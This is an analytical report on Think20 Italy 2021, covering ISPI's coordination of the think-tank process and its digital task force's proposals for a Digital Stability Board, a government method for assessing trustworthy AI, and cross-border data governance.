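# Think20 Italy 2021: ISPI's coordination and the digital task force's proposals on AI and data

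## How ISPI ran Think20 Italy and its digital task force

Think20 (T20) is the group through which think tanks and research centres advise the G20, the forum of major economies. Its chair changes each year with the G20 presidency. The Italian Institute for International Political Studies (ISPI), a research institute in Milan, chaired it in 2021, when Italy held the presidency. T20 Italy worked through eleven task forces. Task Force 4, on digital transformation, published proposals for a new global board for digital technologies, a method for governments to put principles of trustworthy AI into practice, and safer cross-border data flows. The G20's digital ministers adopted a declaration on some of the same subjects in Trieste that August, and the leaders adopted theirs in Rome in October. It is harder to tell whether the think tanks influenced those declarations than whether the declarations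 resemble the proposals, and the answer depends partly on how and when the think tanks worked.

### The G20 and its engagement groups

In 2021 the G20's members were 19 countries and the European Union. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and became a leaders' forum at the Washington summit of November 2008, during the financial crisis. Its members account for around 85% of world GDP, over 75% of world trade and about two-thirds of the world's population, according to the Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026). The G20 has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency for a year, sets the agenda and hosts the meetings. The South African Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) lists informality and the rotating presidency first among the G20's working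 methods.

Most of the G20's work happens below the level of the leaders. Officials negotiate drafts in working groups, ministers adopt declarations on their own subjects, and the leaders adopt a general declaration at their summit. Armando Varricchio, Italy's ambassador to Germany and a former G20 sherpa (the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf), counted 20 ministerial meetings and 62 working-group meetings under the Italian presidency. Officials worked on digital policy in the Digital Economy Task Force, which was separate from T20's Task Force 4.

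Engagement groups are recognised non-governmental groups that advise the G20. Italy had nine in 2021, including B20 for business and T20 for think tanks. T20 started as an informal network in the early 2010s and took its present form during Germany's presidency in 2017, when task forces on particular issues became its main structure. This history comes from *Proposals to Make the T20 a More Impactful, Effective, and Continuous Think Tank Process* (Berger, Scholz et al., 2021), a critique by twelve long-standing participants.

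None of the resulting texts is legally binding on governments. In *T20 2021 Recommendations Realized at the G20 Rome Summit* (2022), Brittaney Warren of the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group describes the leaders' commitments as "politically binding" and puts average compliance with them since 2008 at 71%. T20 texts carry less weight than these commitments because no government negotiates or signs them. The Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a Rome institute that has taken part in the T20 since 2015, says in *The Think-20 (T20)* that the group presents its conclusions to the G20 as "policy-options, not recommendations". T20 Italy, however, used the word "recommendations" throughout.

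Italy inherited a digital debate shaped by two G20 positions from 2019, when Japan held the presidency. One was the G20 AI Principles, which trade and digital economy ministers adopted in Tsukuba in June 2019. The text came from a recommendation that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, had adopted a month earlier. Under the principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human-centred values and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust and secure, and have someone accountable for it. Further recommendations cover public policy, such as research funding and training. Each government decides how to apply them.

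The other was "data free flow with trust". Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, proposed it at Davos in January 2019, and the G20 leaders adopted the phrase in Osaka that June. It combines two aims that are in tension, letting data cross borders and protecting privacy, security and intellectual property when it does. The leaders did not define how much protection would amount to trust. They also disagreed despite sharing the phrase, and India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to join the "Osaka Track", the process for negotiating digital trade rules that Abe launched at the summit.

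### ISPI's work as chair

ISPI was National Coordinator and Chair of T20 in 2021, with IAI as Co-Chair and Bocconi University in Milan as Summit Co-Chair, according to T20 Italy's *Final Communiqué* (2021). IAI coordinated five task forces, on health, trade, development, infrastructure and migration, according to its *G20 Italy*. The G20 Research Group's *T20 Italy 2021 Policy Briefs* lists eleven task forces, which left six to ISPI: climate, digital transformation, social cohesion, multilateralism, international finance and the reform of T20 itself. The task force on T20 reform was the Italian chair's own initiative.

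As chair, ISPI first invited experts to co-chair the task forces. The Ecologic Institute in Berlin, for example, reported that ISPI had asked its researcher Camilla Bausch to co-chair the one on climate. An open call then brought in about 650 abstracts for policy briefs, from around 1,800 co-authors. By 9 February 2021 the co-chairs had chosen over 160, according to T20 Italy's *Abstracts and Co-Chairs Composition* (2021). They accepted roughly one in four, an average of about fifteen briefs for each task force.

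While the authors wrote, ISPI and its partners held an online opening conference, for which over 3,000 people registered, according to T20 Italy's *About Diana Orefice* (2021). T20 Italy's *Joint Climate Statement of G20 Engagement Groups* (2021) reports that the organisers had added 18 roundtables and three high-level forums by September. In June, ISPI also ran a Global Policy Forum with a University of Pennsylvania programme on think tanks. It drew more than 1,000 people from over 700 think tanks, according to Penn Today's *Global Policy Forum focuses on ‘People, Planet, and Prosperity’*.

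ISPI convened that forum to discuss the preliminary recommendations, according to the invitation in T20 Italy's *People, Planet & Prosperity Global Policy Forum* (2021). T20 Italy also put the task forces' partial findings into an online survey, with boxes for readers' own comments and proposals. T20 Italy (2021) later posted Task Force 4's preliminary recommendations on a separate page.

T20 also addressed the ministers directly during the year. Its finance task force, for instance, prepared a T20 statement for the meeting of economy and finance ministers, and T20 issued a joint statement with B20 on digital policy. The communiqué, which came last, condensed the work of all eleven task forces into 220 recommendations, by Warren's count. Its drafters grouped them by G20 working group so that officials could find the part that concerned them.

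The independence of this process is debatable. Berger and colleagues argue that T20 should take no direction from governments and keep its distance from actors with narrow interests. IAI's *T20* states that the Italian prime minister's office appointed IAI as a scientific adviser to the presidency and funded its T20 work together with a foundation, Compagnia di San Paolo. T20 Italy's *Global Policy Forum Programme* (2021) lists Emma Bonino, a sitting senator, as lead co-chair of the migration task force and ISPI's president, Giampiero Massolo, as head of the task force on multilateralism. These close ties between the presidency and the group advising it gave the think tanks access but reduced their distance from government, though none of this shows that anyone steered a recommendation.

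### Task Force 4 and its authors

The digital task force had a wide remit. T20 Italy's *Digital Transformation* lists nine policy areas:

- digital technology in health care
- a digital-led recovery from COVID-19
- digital education and training
- the effects of new technologies and AI on employment
- cyber security and data privacy
- a "Global governance framework for data flows and AI"
- competition policy in the digital economy
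- public-private cooperation on digital infrastructure
- the effects of digitalisation on global value chains

The lead co-chair was Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of industrial bioengineering and former Italian education minister who became president of Italy's National Research Council that spring. The workshop programme, T20 Italy's *Should We Trust Digital Technologies?* (2021), lists three co-chairs: Robert Fay of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank; Pencho Kuzev of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation; and Erica Borghard of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. Alberto Guidi, a research assistant at ISPI, coordinated the group. The task force's page profiles other experts, including Syed Munir Khasru, who heads a think tank founded in Bangladesh, and Paul Grainger of University College London.

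At least fourteen briefs came out of the task force. T20 Italy (2021) posted eight in its August archive, and ten are in the Global Solutions Initiative's *TF4*, with four titles common to both. Most have little to do with governing AI. They deal with platform work, children's learning, fake news, food supply chains and the cyber resilience of banks, among other things. Four bear squarely on AI or data governance:

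- Fay and Rohinton Medhora, CIGI's president, wrote *A global governance framework for digital technologies*, the source of the proposal for a Digital Stability Board.
- The philosopher Luciano Floridi, Francesca Rossi of IBM and four co-authors, three of them from the Pontifical Academy for Life, wrote *Human-centric AI*.
- Susan Aaronson of George Washington University and three trade specialists wrote on making "data free flow with trust" work in practice.
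- Dennis Snower and Paul Twomey wrote *Implementing humanistic digital governance*.

Two more, on access to platforms' data and on sharing health data, touch the subject from the side of competition and medicine.

Fay was therefore both a co-chair of the task force and an author of one of its briefs. Since the co-chairs chose the abstracts, he belonged to the group that decided whether his own institute's proposal went forward. He may have stood aside from that decision, or the co-chairs may have asked him for a brief outside the open call. Khasru and Grainger also wrote briefs, on development strategy and on fake news, although the page does not list a particular role for either man. T20 Italy's announcement of the selection gives no criteria, scoring or rule for conflicts of interest. In April 2021, Berger and colleagues complained that the wider T20 also had "no shared principles, statutes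 or code of conducts".

The overlap was common in T20 and partly resulted from its design. UNU-CRIS (2021), a United Nations University institute in Bruges, reported that four of its researchers had served on two task forces and co-written two briefs. Berger and colleagues point out that, with an open call, the experts who belong to a task force in a given year are the ones who write for it. A T20 brief is best read as its named authors' considered proposal, chosen by colleagues who might also be contributors. Publication in the series is weaker evidence of quality than acceptance by a journal with independent referees.

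ISPI held two events for the task force in June, and the main authors on AI and data took part. The first was a public High-Level Forum on digital transformation, one of three in the series. T20 Italy lists the consultancy Deloitte as co-promoter, and the speakers included three Deloitte executives and representatives of Google and Huawei. Floridi spoke in the first panel, on future scenarios. Anna Ascani, an undersecretary at Italy's Ministry of Economic Development, helped open the forum, and Carrozza closed it with Maximo Ibarra, chair of B20's digital task force. The second event was a closed-door workshop with CIGI on trust in digital technologies. Medhora opened it with Paolo Magri, ISPI's executive vice president and the chair of T20 Italy. Fay moderated the session on AI and data flows, and Aaronson sat on its panel.

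At these meetings, the authors could reach officials and business before their briefs were public. Ascani's opening address shows that the ministry had direct contact with the task force's leaders two months before Trieste, but it is weak evidence that anyone in government took up a proposal.

### The calendar of 2021

A text can shape a declaration only if its contents reach the drafters in time, so the order of events matters for any claim of influence. The Italian government's *Italian G20 Presidency* (2021) gives the start date of the presidency and the date of the Rome summit, and the Italian Ministry of Economic Development (2021) gives the date of the Trieste meeting.

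| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2020 | Italy's G20 presidency begins | Italian government |
| 8–9 February 2021 | T20 opening conference | T20 Italy |
| 9 June | High-Level Forum on digital transformation | T20 Italy |
| 15 June | Closed-door workshop with CIGI | T20 Italy |
| 22–23 June | Global Policy Forum | T20 Italy |
| By 12 July | Task Force 4's preliminary recommendations online | T20 Italy |
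| By 4 August | Joint statement with B20 online | T20 Italy |
| 5 August | Digital ministers meet in Trieste | Italian Ministry of Economic Development |
| Later in August | Full briefs online, in PDFs dated September | T20 Italy |
| 4–6 October | T20 summit in Milan | T20 Italy |
| 30–31 October | Leaders' summit in Rome | Italian government |

The full briefs came too late for the digital ministers. Before Trieste, officials could read only the preliminary version, the survey that accompanied the June forum and, at the very end, the joint statement. Even these were late by the standard of Berger and colleagues, who observe that a G20 working group can typically take up new proposals only at its first or second meeting of the year. The Digital Economy Task Force held its second meeting in March, when AI in the public sector, digital identity, rights and agile regulation were already under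 discussion. At that point Task Force 4 had chosen abstracts but published no recommendations. Its authors could still have talked to officials privately, and some probably did, but any topic that the ministers' declaration shares with their proposals may simply come from the agenda the presidency set in the winter.

The think tanks had more time to influence the leaders' summit. Their briefs were public for about two months before it, and the communiqué for more than three weeks. The T20 summit also gave them access to people involved in the outcome. Eridani, writing for Bocconi, named four Italian ministers among the speakers, including Vittorio Colao, who was responsible for digital transition. By October, however, the digital ministers had already agreed on their text.

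ISPI's leaders knew about the problem. In September 2021, Magri, Alturki and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reforming the T20* that future chairs release briefs in step with the official G20 timetable instead of "all at once shortly before the G20 summit". They also wanted the T20's chairs to meet the presidency before the research started, and each task force to produce only two or three joint briefs a year. Task Force 4 had produced at least fourteen. Much of this came almost word for word from the paper Berger and colleagues had submitted in April. The source of the ideas is easy to trace here because Magri and colleagues describe their document as a collection of ideas from the reform task force's co-chairs and other experts.

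## Two proposals for governing AI: a Digital Stability Board and a method for governments

Two of Task Force 4's briefs recommended that the G20 create a new body for AI. *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (Fay and Medhora, 2021) proposed a Digital Stability Board to coordinate rules for data, AI and online platforms across countries. *Human-Centric AI* (Casalone, Floridi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for governments to measure the trustworthiness of AI in their health, education and other systems, and a G20 agency to keep the measurements comparable.

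### The argument for a Digital Stability Board

Fay and Medhora observe that three powers make most of the world's digital rules. The United States leaves much to its companies. Its trade agreements keep data flowing across borders, largely back to American firms, and include safe-harbour provisions that make social media content hard to regulate. The EU has no digital giants and relies on law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation, which binds any company that uses Europeans' personal data. China keeps its data at home, promotes national champions and wants to lead in setting global technical standards. Most people live in other countries, which often have to choose which of the three to follow and have little say in its rules.

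Fay and Medhora compare the big platforms to banks and insurers before the financial crisis. In the 1990s and 2000s, those firms grew very large under light regulation, on the theory that self-interest and concern for their reputations would restrain them. That theory failed in the crisis. Fay and Medhora see the platforms in a similar position because they operate across borders, follow their own codes of conduct and disclose little about how they work. The platforms have become "systemic operators with little oversight", where "systemic" is used as in finance, for a firm so connected to everything else that its failures harm the whole system.

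The precedent for a remedy is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), created in 2009. Ten years earlier, the G7 had set up a Financial Stability Forum where officials exchanged information about financial risks. Fay and Medhora call it a "talk shop", since no country had to act on its recommendations. At the London summit in April 2009, the G20 leaders turned the forum into the FSB, with more members, a broader mandate and a full-time secretary general, as the FSB (2009) announced that day. They endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh in September, according to a later notice from the FSB (2009). They did this without a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify anything. CIGI, Fay and Medhora's institute, concludes in its slides that "If we can regulate global banks, we can regulate global tech firms".

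Fay had made this proposal before Italy's presidency, and T20 Italy gave it a route to the G20. The brief credits the idea to his 2019 essay in *Models for Platform Governance*, a CIGI series by Owen, Docquir and colleagues.

### How the board would work

A Plenary would meet once a year, and perhaps more often at first, to set objectives and decide what results it expected. Working groups would do the detailed work and report back to the Plenary, which would answer to the G20. Governments, regulators, standard-setting bodies, civil society and the platforms would all take part. Fay and Medhora give the board five objectives:

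1. Coordinate standards, regulations and policies for data and AI, on subjects that include privacy, algorithmic accountability, disinformation, competition and electoral integrity.
2. Monitor whether governments and platforms apply them. The findings could feed into OECD peer reviews and the country assessments of the IMF and World Bank, and the social media platforms would undergo peer review too.
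3. Assess risks in the digital economy, including the unintended effects of new regulation.
4. Try out new forms of governance in regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials under a regulator's eye.
5. Pass the results to other organisations and to national governments, particularly where capacity is limited.

The board's first job would be to coordinate technical standards. Laws lag behind technology, and a standard can fill the gap until legislators write it into a regulation. In 2021, several organisations were writing standards for AI and data, but nobody coordinated their work. They included the International Telecommunication Union, the engineers' association IEEE and a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. Fay and Medhora wanted a Digital Standards Working Group to produce harmonised standards for the whole chain, from the collection of data to the platforms that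 run algorithms on it.

Assessing risks would be harder, because the board would need access to the platforms' data and algorithms. Fay and Medhora expect the platforms to fight this, but argue that regulators already have comparable access to banks and drug companies.

### How far the banking analogy holds

The FSB's decisions are not binding, and its charter lists monitoring, peer review and disclosure as its means of promoting agreed standards. Its leverage came from its members. The 2009 rules reserved national seats in the Plenary for central bank governors or their deputies, heads of the main supervisory agencies and deputy finance ministers. These officials could change how their countries supervised banks. As a condition of membership, their governments had committed to implement international financial standards and accept periodic peer reviews. The bodies that wrote those standards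 also agreed to report to the FSB.

A digital board would start with much less than the FSB did, because few governments have one authority that supervises platforms as a central bank supervises banks. Different agencies are usually responsible for privacy, competition, telecoms and elections. Fay and Medhora attribute the FSB's success partly to forums that include civil society, but the 2009 Plenary consisted of public authorities and international bodies. Their proposed board would include the platforms in its working groups, which would give it technical knowledge but risk letting the companies soften the rules they are supposed to follow.

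The FSB's record is also more mixed than the brief suggests when it says the FSB "delivered" global financial reform. In the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), its external chair, Randal Quarles, found much progress but also "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". Governments had largely completed the reforms of derivatives markets but had still not fully applied Basel III, the main post-crisis rules for banks, whose implementation timeline was approaching two decades.

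Another financial body, the Financial Action Task Force, may be the better model. Wagman (2026) recommends it. The task force sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and it also avoided a long treaty process. But it penalizes non-compliance by publishing lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there. Fay and Medhora propose no comparable penalty.

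A further difficulty is that countries may not share an interest in common rules. The FSB's secretary general explained in *Multilateralism, Utopia and the Financial Stability Board* (2026) that financial risk moves to wherever the rules are weakest, so countries with open markets suffer from lax supervision abroad. The speech allows that an economy that let no capital in or out might argue that common rules were irrelevant to it. China's digital sphere, as Fay and Medhora describe it, comes close to that case. The United States has a different reason to hold back, because the existing rules favour its companies. The FSB decides by consensus, so a digital board on the same pattern would need both countries to agree.

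The three powers might agree on some subjects, since all have reason to want secure networks and products that work together. They have far less in common on social media content and electoral integrity, which Fay and Medhora also want the board to cover. The brief proposes allowing "national variation to reflect different values and cultures". This makes agreement easier, but a content standard that left every government free to follow its own values would change little. Technical standards are therefore the most plausible place to begin, although the powers are rivals there too, because China wants to lead in setting them.

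Fay had considered how to proceed without the great powers. In *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, Fay wanted the process open to every country and organisation that wished to join. CIGI's slides suggested starting with a "coalition of the willing", the International Grand Committee, in which parliamentarians from several countries had jointly questioned platforms. Such a coalition could begin without the United States or China, but it would have little power over companies based there. A related article from the Indian think tank ORF, written before India's G20 presidency, concedes that global governance would need "substantial political will" and looks to India for leadership.

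Fay and Medhora argue that a new institution is needed because the IMF and World Bank are already fully occupied, no existing body covers the whole range of digital issues, and leaving reform to the existing bodies would keep it piecemeal. They are right about the fragmentation, but a new board would reduce it only if the existing bodies agreed to report to it, as the financial standard-setters did in 2009. The G20 cannot instruct ISO and IEEE to do so, because they are non-governmental organisations.

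### What became of the board

The G20 has not created a Digital Stability Board, but the idea won the support of Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization. Lamy and Bruno Liebhaberg, who directs CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, led a year-long project with some 30 contributors. CERRE's *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems* (2022), which came out of the project, recommended that the G20 set up a board of that name to monitor business practices, technology and regulation, and to outline policy options. The shared name suggests that the idea came from Fay, directly or through others.

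Think tanks were still asking for someone to steer AI standards in 2024. *Towards Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (Gerundino, Hearn and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the G7 form an advisory group to set priorities for the standards organisations. Two of the co-authors, Snower and Twomey, had written for Task Force 4. By 2024 the ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 25 standards and was preparing 31 more.

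The FSB has taken on some of the work within finance. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to brief FSB members on cyber vulnerabilities that its model Mythos had found, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, had requested the briefing. It depended on Anthropic's consent, whereas Fay and Medhora wanted the kind of access that bank supervisors have. In August Bailey warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that such models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, as the FSB (2026) reported. He wanted safe release "on a global basis" to be a priority, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). He also warned that many countries have no systems for managing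 the deployment of advanced models, Seers reported for Reuters. The FSB can press for such systems, but its mandate covers only financial stability.

The United Nations has taken up other parts of the proposal. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other groups discuss what to do about them. The panel's annual report resembles the yearly publication on digital risks that Fay and Medhora imagined, and the dialogue lets countries outside the three spheres take part. Neither body sets standards or reviews compliance. Both came out of the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, so their resemblance to the 2021 brief is poor evidence that it influenced them.

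AI governance is still criticised as fragmented. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommends a single framework to unify the scattered initiatives, with a common approach to evaluating the most advanced models. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argues that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

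### A method for governments

By 2021, many states had published AI strategies and the G20 had its AI Principles, but a commitment to transparency did not give a health ministry specific steps to follow. To help each government act on such commitments, the brief by Casalone and colleagues proposes a Foundational Framework, which defines the goals, and an Operational Framework for reaching them.

The Foundational Framework has six pillars. Meaningful human control requires that people can supervise an AI system, intervene in it and remain responsible for what it does. Transparency and explainability support that control, because people must understand how a system reached a decision to supervise it. Under fairness and justice, governments would measure whether AI reduces discrimination or adds to it. Inclusiveness means involving everyone affected, with particular attention to the Global South,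 people in poverty, people with disabilities and minorities. Sustainability covers the environment and future generations. Education includes ethics courses for engineers, retraining for workers and basic AI literacy for the public.

The Operational Framework starts with a shared glossary, because two governments could both report progress on "fairness" and mean different things by it. Each government then describes its position in a three-dimensional matrix, whose axes are the pillars, a scale of maturity, and the functions of the State, such as healthcare, welfare, the legal system and education. The matrix shows the country's maturity on each pillar within each function.

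To find that level, the government uses key performance indicators. The authors want the G20 or a similar organisation to choose these, so that results are comparable across countries. Once the assessment has established the current status, or "AS-IS", the government sets a target, the "TO-BE", according to its own priorities. It then writes a roadmap listing actions, milestones and the people responsible for them.

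The brief gives one sample indicator, "public sharing of the data used for the training of algorithms", which measures transparency. The table applies this indicator to healthcare. The steps come from Casalone and colleagues, but all the numbers and levels are invented for illustration.

| Step | Transparency in healthcare (illustrative figures) |
|---|---|
| Choose an indicator | Share of the health system's algorithms whose training data are public |
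| Assess the current status | 3 of 20 algorithms, or 15%: level 1 of 5 |
| Set a target status | 10 of 20 algorithms, or 50%: level 3 of 5 |
| Write a roadmap | The health ministry publishes training data for seven more algorithms within three years |
| Track progress | The ministry repeats the count every year |

The method sets no thresholds, so it doesn't determine whether the 15% in the example is a level 1. It also gives no weights, and a simple count treats a tool that books appointments the same as one that reads cancer scans. A ministry could exploit this by adding 20 trivial tools with public training data. Its score would rise to 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, and it would pass its target without opening up any of the 17 algorithms it had kept closed.

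Healthcare is also a problem because the training data are often patients' records. Publishing them could violate privacy, but a ministry that rightly refused would score badly. An indicator based on whether the ministry publicly describes the data would avoid this, but would give outsiders less to check.

Assessing each of six pillars for each of four State functions would require 24 assessments per country, or 456 for the G20's 19 member countries, even with only one indicator per assessment. The brief proposes no penalty for a government that skips the exercise or rates itself too generously.

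### The G20-AI agency and the advice on law

Casalone and colleagues wanted a new agency, G20-AI, to run the common parts of the method. It would write the glossary, define the indicators, help less advanced countries and set milestones and timelines for all governments. Setting these milestones and timelines could conflict with each State's freedom to choose its own targets, and Casalone and colleagues do not explain which would prevail. Every government would also have an independent ethics committee with members from several disciplines, and representatives of these committees would sit on a G20-level ethics committee.

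The brief advises governments never to recognise machines as moral agents or give them an "electronic personality", which the European Parliament had raised as a possibility for advanced robots in 2017. It classes AI systems as things that perform tasks without awareness. That does not settle the legal question by itself, because companies also lack awareness and have legal personality. The pillar of human control gives a better reason. If an AI system could be liable in its own right, its owner might use it to escape responsibility, and a victim might be left to sue a defendant with no money.

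They also advise governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and to apply each country's rules to anyone who deploys AI there. The same image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or pick out demonstrators in a crowd, and a rule about uses can treat these differently. The approach works less well for a general model that can help with thousands of tasks, including attacks on banks. In 2026, Bailey was concerned about the release of such models, which comes before any particular use.

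Rossi was IBM's global leader for AI ethics, and Roberto Villa, another author, belonged to IBM's Italian foundation. IBM and the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institution for bioethics, had both signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. The brief cites the Call and many IBM toolkits and policy pages, including IBM's case for "precision regulation", which also directs rules at particular uses. IBM develops and sells AI, so it stands to gain if the legal burden falls mainly on those who deploy it. The brief discloses the authors' affiliations, and its argument for regulating particular uses has merit regardless of IBM's interest.

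No G20-AI agency followed. Other organisations compare governments, but on different questions. Gerundino and colleagues cite an assessment by the consultancy Oxford Insights that used 39 indicators to score 181 countries on their preparedness to use AI in public services. A government can score well on such a measure and still use AI unfairly. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023, is closer to what Casalone and colleagues had in mind, because governments apply it with UNESCO's help and receive recommendations for reform. However, it examines a country's laws, institutions and skills as a whole rather than scoring each pillar for each function of the State.

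## Proposals on cross-border data and personal control

The G20 endorsed "data free flow with trust" in 2019 without settling what would create the trust. Two of Task Force 4's briefs offered answers. *Actions to make "data free flow with trust" operational in practice* (Aaronson, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) dealt mainly with how governments with different privacy laws could let data pass between them. *Implementing Humanistic Digital Governance* (Snower and Twomey, 2021) focused on the companies that collect the data and proposed giving legal control of it to the people it describes.

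### Why trade rules are not enough

Between 2010 and 2020, governments introduced an estimated 287 measures on the use, transfer and storage of data. Aaronson and colleagues take this figure from the trade economists Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz. Many of the measures restrict data flows, and a firm that works in several countries has to comply with each country's rules. The brief also cites an Oxford Internet Institute poll from December 2020, in which 71% of internet users worried about how others might collect, analyse and monetise their data.

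The brief links the two figures by arguing that people distrust companies and governments with their data, so governments keep the data at home or apply their own laws abroad. Other governments then object, and trust falls further. The poll is evidence only of the distrust, because people can worry just as much about a company in their own country. Some governments also keep data at home to make surveillance easier or to favour local firms, and better privacy protection would not change their minds.

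Trade agreements can bar governments from restricting data arbitrarily, and Aaronson and colleagues value the predictability this brings. But they argue that such agreements guarantee only as much openness as existing trust allows. Privacy, cyber security and AI standards lie largely outside trade negotiators' control. Aaronson and colleagues therefore propose building trust by giving users more say over their data domestically and having regulators from different countries cooperate regularly.

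### One transfer under two systems

Their most concrete proposal concerns two existing systems for moving personal data. The Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, certifies companies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Commission can instead decide that a whole country's protection of personal data is "adequate".

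For example, the Singapore subsidiary of a Japanese clothing chain may want to send its customers' purchase histories to head office in Japan. Under CBPR, head office applies to an Accountability Agent, a certifier approved by the participating governments. The agent compares the company's privacy practices with a common list of requirements and certifies the company if it meets them. Singapore accepts the certificate as a legal basis for the transfer, so the subsidiary can send the records without anyone having to decide whether Japanese law as a whole is as strict as Singapore's. If head office misuses the records, a customer can complain to the agent, and Japan's privacy regulator can step in.

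If the subsidiary were in France instead, it could send the records to head office in Japan without a certificate or a special contract, because the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Japan in 2019. The Commission first had to examine Japan's privacy law, its regulator, the remedies open to individuals and the state's access to data. Head office would have to follow Japanese law and the extra rules that Japan adopted for European data. If head office were in a country without an adequacy decision, the subsidiary would normally need another safeguard, such as contract clauses that the Commission has approved.

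Certification and adequacy decisions each partly fill a gap in the other. A certificate covers one company and cannot limit what a government demands from it. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's arrangement for transfers to the United States, largely because of surveillance by American agencies, which no company's certificate could have prevented. An adequacy decision takes account of surveillance, but it can take years to negotiate, and if a court annuls it, thousands of firms lose their legal basis for transfers at once.

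Aaronson and colleagues want both systems to be open to any country that meets the criteria. They also want the systems to become interoperable eventually, so that approval under one would help a firm under the other. They point out that the EU accounted for 28% of world trade in 2020 and APEC for 47%. These figures measure trade in goods and services, not data. The APEC share also includes China and other economies that did not take part in CBPR, which had only nine participants.

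The request also fits APEC better than the EU. CBPR was closed to economies outside APEC, whereas the Commission could already assess any country and had approved Argentina and New Zealand, among others. The European system's standard of protection kept most countries out. The paper acknowledges that many people think full interoperability is infeasible, but responds that Japan and Korea had met the requirements of both systems. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the Commission's decision on Japan does not let a Japanese company pass European data on to a third country based on a CBPR certificate alone.

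### A charter, data trusts and another board

To bring the two systems closer, Aaronson and colleagues propose a universal privacy charter based on principles that the existing laws share. Although they call on the G20 in their heading to initiate the charter, in the text below it they ask members only to decide "if they wish to engage in conversation" about one.

Aaronson and colleagues also wanted the World Trade Organization (WTO) to finish its talks on electronic commerce among 86 members. The negotiators were seeking binding rules on subjects such as data flows, electronic signatures and spam. Aaronson and colleagues proposed adding "soft law", or non-binding commitments, under which national regulators would consult each other on how their privacy laws work in practice. Regulators could start these consultations without changing any law, but could also ignore them without penalty.

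Other proposals deal with companies and their users. Most privacy laws rely on "notice and consent", in which a company publishes its terms and the user ticks a box. Aaronson and colleagues argue that people have neither the time nor the legal knowledge to make this a real choice. The approach also suits a single website purchase better than a house full of connected devices. They cite a Cisco estimate of over 27 billion networked devices in 2021, up from 17 billion in 2016. They ask the G20 to encourage a replacement, with experts in technology and human behaviour involved, but do not design one themselves.

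They do describe two schemes that might form part of it. In a "privacy marketplace", people would specify in advance how firms may use their data, and firms could have to pay them. In a "data trust", a neutral third party would manage many people's data under agreed rules, so that nobody has to approve each transaction. The authors also warn that data trusts could let firms hoard data, and that a government that favoured local trusts might break its trade commitments.

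The brief proposes guidelines on how multinational companies handle data, modelled on the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which date from 1976. A new G20 Data Governance Board would draft them. It would bring together regulators from the G20 countries, start work in 2022 and report every year on "data free flow with trust". It would also discuss AI frameworks and cyber security, so its work would overlap heavily with that of Fay and Medhora's Digital Stability Board. T20's final communiqué endorsed the Digital Stability Board but left out the Data Governance Board. Its trade section also suggested a "Sustainable Technology Board", another body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, to ease rivalry over technology and foreign digital investment.

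### Digital barter and three kinds of data

Snower and Twomey trace most of the internet's problems to what they call "third-party funded digital barter". Users get a service free or cheaply and give up personal data for nothing, while advertisers and others who want to influence them pay for the service. In an ordinary purchase, the seller has to please the person who pays. Here the payer and the user are different people, so the service earns more by holding users' attention and predicting their behaviour, even when this does them no good. Data brokers, which trade in personal data, may have no relationship with the user at all.

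The brief attributes a long list of harms to this misalignment, including manipulation, poor mental health, a shrinking tax base and damage to democracy, but it asserts most of these links without testing them. Advertisers have also long paid for newspapers and television, so outside funding cannot be the whole problem. The amount of personal data is new, and it allows a company to tailor its influence to each user.

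Snower and Twomey would replace the single legal category of personal data with three, which they had set out in *Humanistic Digital Governance* (Snower and Twomey, 2020). Official data need authentication by the state or another trusted source. Privy data concern one person and need no authentication. Collective data are data that people agree to share within a defined group. Snower and Twomey also divide privy data by whether the person or someone else produced them.

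| Kind of data | Example | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Passport number, date of birth | The person decides who may use it; a trusted source vouches for its accuracy |
| Privy, from the person | Photographs | The person is the only legal source |
| Privy, from others | A profile inferred from web searches | The holder may use it only in the person's interests |
| Collective | Records that members of a farming cooperative pool | A "data commons" with a legal duty to its members |

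The proposed rule for profiles comes from medicine and law. A doctor holds intimate information about a patient but must use it for the patient's benefit, with exceptions such as reporting an infectious disease. Under the proposed rule, a company that inferred from a user's searches that the user was depressed could not sell that inference to a casino.

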